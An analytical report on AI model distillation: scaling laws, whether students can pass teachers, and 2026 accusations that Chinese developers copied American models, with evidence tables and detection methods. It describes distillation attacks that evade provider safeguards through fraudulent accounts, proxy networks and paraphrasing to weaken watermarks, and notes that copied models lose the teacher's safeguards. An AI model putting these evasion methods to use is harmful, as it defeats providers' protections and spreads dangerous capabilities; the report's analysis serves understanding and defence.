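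A student can also be too weak for its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Their students learned from the teacher's token probabilities and had no other training, so the results apply only loosely to a company that fine-tunes a finished base model on copied text. They fitted the formula

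L_S = L_T + g × (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ

where L_S and L_T are the student's and the teacher's losses on ordinary text (lower is better), N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, a, b and c are fitted constants. The factor g expresses how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

L₀ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d and f are constants.

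As N and D grow, the second term of the first formula shrinks and the student approaches its teacher. In this formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g. For a weak student, the rise in g eventually outweighs the fall in L_T, and a stronger teacher then produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Larger students can make use of better teachers.

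A student can gain a lot even from a much larger teacher. DeepSeek's smallest student had about 1/450 as many weights as its teacher, R1, but scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The student might have gained more from a weaker teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the developer has enough data and computing power. Distillation was more efficient only below a certain budget, which rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A company that copies a model through an API meets the second condition, because someone else has already paid to train the teacher. Ordinary training may also take longer to catch up on reasoning, since the web holds a great deal of text but relatively few detailed records of people working through hard problems.

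The remaining limit is the range of tasks that the training data covers. Gudibande and colleagues found it much easier to copy ChatGPT's ability on one task than to copy the whole model. They tested their students on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. Training on broad ChatGPT conversations lowered the larger LLaMA model's score from 20 to 15. Training it instead on only 6,000 questions and answers of the same type as the test raised its score to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31.

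Coverage also depends on which part of the teacher's output the student is trained on. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a student with 0.6 billion weights to summarise news articles, using a reasoning model's final answers without its reasoning traces. The student closed 92% of the gap to its teacher in summary length, but only 12% in faithfulness to the article. This is weak evidence because the student was tiny and the test used only 93 articles, but the result resembles the 2023 finding that style is easier to copy than substance.

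### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the teacher's ability is roughly an upper limit for models trained by imitation, and the Shanghai team that copied o1 warned of the same limit. Such a limit makes sense for a student that learns only to reproduce its teacher's text. In DeepSeek's comparison, the 32-billion-weight student, trained without reinforcement learning, scored below R1 on all four tests.

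However, the limit is not strict, because some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained ended with a lower loss than their teachers. The fitted formula never predicts this, since its constants are all positive. The researchers call these cases weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable learner improves on a less capable teacher. A follower that copies a frontier model is usually in the opposite position, because its base model is weaker than the leader's.

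Filtering the teacher's outputs is a more practical way past the limit. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten. If the developer discards the seven failures, the student trains only on correct solutions and may learn to solve such problems more than 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the reward depends on whether the answer is correct rather than on what the teacher would have written. It is therefore plausible for a student to overtake its teacher in subjects where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding. Overtaking the teacher overall is less plausible, because the student has no comparable way to improve on the teacher's judgement or general knowledge.

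### Abilities outside the copied subjects

In September 2026 Anthropic said that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model can help to achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and cyber operations, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It explained that general reasoning ability drives performance on nearly every task, so a competitor that copies the reasoning also gains in areas it never asked about. If that is correct, blocking dangerous questions would not keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and the student would have those abilities without the teacher's safeguards, which Anthropic says do not transfer.

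Anthropic published the claim without an experimental design or scores. The closest available description is of a related test in the company's risk report from the previous month. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, Anthropic tested two defences that summarise or paraphrase the model's reasoning. It fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its production service and tested them on agentic coding, cyber-offence and biology. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the student makes a real improvement on tests like these. The defences clearly reduced the student's gains in coding and cyber-offence, but the results in biology were mixed. The commentary gives no figures.

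The test supports the view that distillation raised cyber ability, because a defence can only reduce a gain that exists. It is much weaker evidence that the gain came from unrelated material. Claude's customers include programmers, security staff and biologists, so production transcripts probably contain some of the subjects that Anthropic tested. The students also started as base models, so part of their improvement may have come from learning to follow instructions and use tools. To separate these effects, a researcher could train one copy of a base model on all the transcripts, a second on the transcripts with everything on biology and security removed, and a third on similar transcripts from a much weaker teacher.

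The test may also have understated what a competitor could achieve. Javaheri and colleagues list it among the evaluations that measure a student straight after distillation, before any reinforcement learning.

Research from outside the company offers some support. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers made it better at harmful tasks, but much less so when the answers came from more distant fields, such as general science or engineering. The Shanghai team's student, which trained only on mathematics, also improved at long-term planning but became less accurate on factual tests. These results suggest that reasoning habits carry over to new subjects more easily than knowledge does. A student that copies coding sessions could then improve at cyber-offence, which uses many of the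 same skills, but gain much less in biology, where it would depend on what its base model already knew.

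## Who has been accused of copying, and on what evidence

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. According to Just Security, security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had observed people with alleged ties to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

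If Microsoft was right, people close to DeepSeek collected a lot of OpenAI's output, but that does not establish whether DeepSeek trained a model on it, or which one. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from customers, so R1 could not have learned to write long reasoning traces from o1's ordinary replies.

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It said V3's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, but conceded that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. To check whether such text could explain R1's reasoning, DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning method to a mathematical Qwen model released before o1. The resulting model beat Qwen's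 tuned version on competition mathematics.

The experiment makes DeepSeek's account plausible, since it suggests that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of reasoning without another reasoning model's text. It cannot prove what R1 was trained on, because nobody outside DeepSeek has seen the training data. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, told Nature that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's output, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method did not need it.

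After the reply, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact in written testimony to a House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He also said that DeepSeek's paper described using external data, but this adds little to the case because external data need not come from a competitor's model.

### The disclosures of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the same committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected new, disguised methods of getting around its defences. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) adds that OpenAI traced most such activity to China and occasionally found signs of it from Russia. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini that month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation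 attacks that clone their AI models* says Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

On 23 February, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it gave a count for each company. It accused Alibaba in a letter to the Senate in June and published much larger numbers in September.

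| Disclosure | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
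| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

These figures cannot be added together, because the two periods for Alibaba overlap by five weeks, but they are consistent with each other. If all 28.8 million exchanges from the June letter are also in the September count, the other 122 million took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, at an average of about 2.2 million a day. That is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports.

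*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, adds the February and June figures to get 44.8 million. The two figures don't overlap, because the June letter concerned a different company, but SCSP warns that they are lower bounds and that nobody has independently verified them.

DeepSeek's numbers grew the most, from 150,000 in the February disclosure to about 860,000 a day in July. The published figures are not enough to tell whether DeepSeek was copying far more by then or Anthropic had become better at spotting it.

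The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how many training examples a company obtained. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up output it had already copied. Some of the accused companies used Claude as a working tool. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and analyse their own software.

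On 30 September, OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of activity in a distillation attack, but was unsure whether the rest was related. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. OpenAI's prompt count covers only two days and one extraction pattern, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's millions.

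### How the requests reached the models

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Developers there reach it mostly through proxy services, known in China as "transfer stations". A transfer station forwards a customer's request through an account it controls and sends back the reply, so the provider sees the proxy's account instead of the customer's. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. The three agencies say Chinese developers also go through cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place.

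Many people use these proxies only to get access to Claude. As SCSP points out, using a proxy does not prove that a customer is distilling. One pool of accounts can also serve several companies, which makes it harder to tell which company is behind each exchange. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

A developer can also buy replies from proxy services, some of which save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts for its training data. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company to collect conversations. The customers who wrote the requests may not know that anyone is training on the answers.

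In relaying, by contrast, the requests come from the accused company's own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, but later replayed their saved sessions through Claude. Some of the forwarded material was sensitive, including live passwords for a Russian government database.

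### What the providers' records can establish

Anthropic says it attributed its February cases with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

The most telling detail comes from the MiniMax campaign, which Anthropic was still watching when it released a new Claude model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but thousands of unrelated people rarely switch together and keep asking about the same narrow set of skills. Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans.

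Records like these are good evidence of who sent the requests and what they asked for, but weaker evidence that the replies were used for training, which normally takes place on machines the provider cannot see. Anthropic says Alibaba used the replies to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. It may have seen more than the distillation requests, because Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.

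Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic, which has published its conclusions but not the logs behind them. OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot requires more trust because, as Johnson notes, the company's post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for it. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

The best evidence independent of the accusers comes from Chinese researchers themselves. The Alibaba and Shanghai papers name OpenAI's models as sources of training data. Reuters also found a February 2026 paper by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan, who had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model. Reuters also found that companies were building software to automate distillation and that specialist workers were preparing the material.

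These open admissions by the people who did the training prove that Chinese developers train on American models' output, and that Alibaba did so for some of its smaller Qwen models. They do not prove that any company ran a covert campaign with fake accounts, or that its best models depended on one.

### What the American government has alleged

The American government made its own accusation on 23 April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models through proxy accounts. In July, according to CyberScoop, Kratsios claimed that Moonshot, whose new Kimi K3 model had impressed many users, had distilled Anthropic's models.

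Hours after Kratsios spoke, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes independent researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence.

In advisory AA26-251A, issued on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. For most of the six companies, the advisory lists the American models they allegedly copied and the skills they were after, but it does not explain how the agencies know. It also says the Chinese government was likely aware. Reuters found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation but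 none that tell companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the government knowing about the copying, but it is not evidence that the government directed it.

Some of the advisory's claims can be checked against release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The original V3 came out in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, but DeepSeek later released updated versions of both. The table compares the dates for most of the twelve models.

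| American model in the advisory | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
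| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Later versions explain most of the list, if "R1 and V3" means every model in the two series. The agencies seem to use names this way elsewhere. They say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, which came out three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro but had later updates.

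DeepSeek cannot have distilled Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also fit the stated period badly. More importantly, of the models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed when DeepSeek trained the original V3 and R1, the models that made it famous.

Other entries suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly. "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" match no OpenAI product, though the agencies may have meant the small versions of GPT-4.1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI published that model's weights under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could train on its output without unauthorised access.

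The claim that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Kimi K3 was out by 23 July. That left roughly six weeks, which is tight but possible because fine-tuning on copied answers is quick. But Anthropic's September report does not support the claim. According to the report, only one misuse case, a distillation case, involved Fable or its more powerful relatives. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned it. Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus. Either the agencies have information that Anthropic left out, or one of the two accounts is wrong.

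It is also unclear how much of the advisory confirms the companies' claims and how much just repeats them. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation. But the advisory covers models from at least four American providers, so it cannot be based on one company's logs alone. It deserves some weight because the agencies that issued it have access to secret intelligence, but its errors make it a poor source on which model was distilled from which.

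### Testing the finished model

In principle, outsiders could settle some of these questions by examining the student model. The simplest test is to ask it what model it is. When DeepSeek's V3 came out in December 2024, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT, and many took this as proof of copying. But a language model cannot look up its own identity. It produces a likely answer based on its training text, and "I am ChatGPT" is a likely answer for any model trained on enough of ChatGPT's replies, whatever their source.

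The web contains many chatbot replies. In December 2023 Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies. An xAI engineer explained that the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT's output while collecting text from the web. The same month, Google's Gemini told users who asked in Chinese what it was that it was a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Google seems unlikely to have copied Baidu's weaker model on purpose.

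A made-up example shows how little such an answer can prove. Suppose 60% of models trained deliberately on ChatGPT's replies call themselves ChatGPT, and 30% of other models do so because of web text. Someone who starts out thinking that copying is as likely as not should then raise the probability only to 67%:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

A correct answer proves even less, since a copier can easily replace every "Claude" in the training data with its own model's name. And if Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, someone who asked "Kimi" for its name may have been talking to Claude. Testers can avoid this problem by running the model themselves if the developer has published its weights.

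A second kind of test measures similarity. The tester gives two models the same prompts and counts how often each uses particular words and phrases. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' frequencies for phrase i, a common measure is

similarity = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√(Σᵢ aᵢ²) × √(Σᵢ bᵢ²))

which is 1 when the two models use the phrases in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. The tester usually leaves out very common words, or compares each frequency with that in human writing, because otherwise every pair of models would look alike.

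A high score can have several innocent causes. Two models may have trained on the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations, or descend from the same open base model. A model trained on Qwen's outputs may also sound like Claude because Qwen had copied Claude first. Changes between versions of one model are better evidence. In May 2025 the developer Sam Paech reported that the updated R1 had moved towards word choices typical of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suggested that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's. DeepSeek built the update on the same V3 base model as the original R1, so web text in the base model's training data cannot explain the change. The agencies later listed Gemini 2.5 among DeepSeek's sources. Public data containing Gemini's replies could still explain the change, but Paech's comparison is the most persuasive of the tests on DeepSeek's models.

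Sunbowen Lee and colleagues combined both approaches in January 2025. They measured how closely models' answers resembled GPT-4o's and pressed the models to contradict themselves about who had made them. DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models gave many suspicious answers about their identity, while Claude and Doubao, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, gave almost none. Doubao's result fits a later account by Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, that ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This match is some evidence that the test measures more than the amount of ChatGPT text on the Chinese web, though one match is not enough to validate it.

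The third method requires the provider to prepare in advance, by adding a watermark to its model's replies. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the model favours green tokens slightly. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text and compute

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

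where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If γ is one half, 10,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,300 gives z = 6, which would happen by chance about once in a billion texts.

A student model trained on watermarked replies picks up part of the preference for green tokens. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues detected this preference with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked. A copier can weaken the trace by having another model rewrite the replies.

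A watermark can also end up in a competitor's model through AI-written text on the web. If a provider watermarks all its replies with one key, its customers will post some of them online, and other developers will collect them innocently. A provider could avoid this by using a separate key for accounts it already suspects, since few of their replies would reach the web. If that watermark turned up in a competitor's model, it would link particular requests to that model, which neither logs nor similarity scores can do alone. Anthropic's disclosures include no such evidence.

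### Replies, interests and copying elsewhere

Apart from DeepSeek's exchange with the Nature reviewers, the accused companies have said very little in response. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the September advisory. Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times about Anthropic's June letter either, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

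The Chinese government has replied for them. Its embassy called the April memo "pure slander", as quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, and in September the foreign ministry urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. The commerce ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) complain in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory contains no evidence.

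That complaint is largely fair. The accusers object to fake accounts and broken terms of service rather than to distillation itself, so defending the technique as normal practice does not answer them. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, though it made no concrete commitments.

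The accusers have a lot to gain. Chinese developers compete with Claude and ChatGPT by offering capable models free or at low prices, and Anthropic presents its findings as a reason to restrict China's access to chips. Many observers also had little sympathy for companies that had trained on other people's work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had paid 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI. The accusers' interests and their own conduct are reasons to want proof, but neither affects whether the copying took place.

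Other American companies have the opposite interest. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it. Nvidia earns money when more developers train models, and Meta said in August that it had used distillation throughout the training of its Muse Glimmer model. Microsoft signed even though its own researchers had raised the early suspicions about DeepSeek.

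A lawsuit would force both sides to produce records. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

Developers outside China have also trained on competitors' outputs. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University built a model called Alpaca from 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They disclosed this, and they barred commercial use partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to build competing models. Gudibande and colleagues, also in California, trained models on ChatGPT's replies the same year. Both were small, public research projects, unlike the covert campaigns that Anthropic describes.

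China's commerce ministry claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The claim is plausible because leading Chinese models are free to download. But that also means much of the copying would be authorised, as Thinking Machines' use of an Alibaba model was.

None of the American disclosures accuses a Western company of a large covert campaign. There may have been none, but the providers are also much less likely to notice one. Chinese companies are not supposed to have access to Claude, so any traffic that Anthropic traces to one is suspicious. An American competitor can open an ordinary business account and send millions of requests, and its distillation would look much like any other customer's heavy use.

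## Whether copying explains how close the followers are

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' development, and a US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

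Outside analysts are divided too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's K3 is so much weaker at some tasks than at others, while some of the researchers Shen quotes emphasise the model's technical innovations. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi calls it "somewhat distilled". None of them estimates how much distillation contributed, which would require knowing how far behind a Chinese developer would be today if it had never trained on an American model's answers.

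### The size of the gap

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the assumption behind it, which amounts to

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the results together gives each model a single number, even if the models took different tests.

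| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | – | about 26 |
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | about 3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | about 9 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 |

The first three gaps are SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's chart, and the scores in the last row also come from SCSP. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every frontier model in that period was American.

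Most estimates for 2026 are near that average or a little below it. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For Kimi K3, released in July, scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, and thezvi's median guess was six months. Both sides have since released stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have changed.

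These lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The follower can take longer than that to reach the leader's present ability. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would take 8.6 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April.

On some measures the gap almost disappears. The Stanford report covered in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, and on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The choice of tests matters a great deal, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show:

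| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

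All four models score so high on the science test that it barely separates them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has not published it, so developers could not have trained for it. Zhipu described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

### Why a narrowing gap does not show its cause

SCSP sees the copying as a threat to America's lead but concedes that "convergence does not establish causation". It acknowledges real engineering gains in China and says that test scores alone cannot separate them from gains due to distillation.

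Followers can catch up for several reasons other than copying. scaling01 points out that the leaders show everyone else which directions work, and that popular tests are easy targets for reinforcement learning. K3 is also a big model, with 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. The measured gap can shrink without any progress by the follower if the leaders withhold their best models. scaling01 believes OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this in July because of legal uncertainty over dangerous abilities.

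The timing doesn't fit either side's account very well. The gap fell from 26 points to three by January 2025. Most of that fall came before the period the agencies describe, as they date the extraction campaigns from "at least late 2024". But copying may have started earlier, and Chinese developers could also have learned from ChatGPT text on the web.

In the second half of 2025, when the alleged campaigns were under way, the best Chinese scores barely changed. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.3 in July, and Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all scored between 144.6 and 145.3 over the next five months. The best American score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November. If copying alone drove Chinese progress, Chinese scores should have risen too. However, the gap narrowed again in 2026, when Anthropic reported far more copying, which could support the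 agencies' view.

scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for the point where Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese scores were flat in those same months. scaling01 did not consider the method a particularly good one.

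A model's mix of strengths and weaknesses is another possible clue. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, although its general scores were close to theirs. Distillation could produce this pattern if American models refuse most requests for working attacks, leaving little to copy. But Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has the opposite pattern, and Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distillation too. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with a model from February 2026 and its overall ability level with one from December 2025. Moonshot, which makes K3, may just have put less work into cyber tasks.

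### The delay of GLM-5.5

A better test would be to cut off a developer's access and see whether its progress slows. Something like this began in autumn 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 26 November, says Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

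Moonshot had similar trouble. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the company, who said that safeguards had slowed its work and that it had begun copying Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy.

This is some of the most direct evidence that Chinese developers depend on distillation, since it concerns what happened when copying became harder. The statements are also somewhat more credible because they embarrass the companies. But they come from one anonymous person at or near each company, and neither gave a figure for the time lost. An insider may also prefer to blame American measures for a delay that had internal causes.

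GLM-5.5 is ambitious, with about 3 trillion weights. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter of that size. Large training runs can fall behind schedule for technical reasons, and Zhipu has also partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, which could cause other problems.

Washington also tightened its chip controls at almost the same time. Suppliers now need an export licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). On 750 H100s, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 would take about five months, and a model the size of GLM-5.5 would probably need far more computing power.

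The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can explain little of Zhipu's failure to release the model that month, but it matters more for later releases. Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and the person who blamed the safeguards said the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. That forecast is about chips, not distillation. Cornelißen also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3, which supports the view that copying was only one factor.

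The safeguards also did not end the copying. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), another Reuters report, says two models released in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, benefited from distilling OpenAI's new model. If a developer only has to copy more slowly, or from a different teacher model, its progress shows only part of what would happen if it could not copy at all.

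### Whether a copier must stay behind

A developer that depends on copying cannot start until the leader releases a model. It then needs time to collect answers and train on them, and its student usually ends up somewhat weaker than the teacher. If these steps take c months, the student falls g points short, and the frontier advances by v points a month, then

lag in months = c + g/v

gap in points = cv + g

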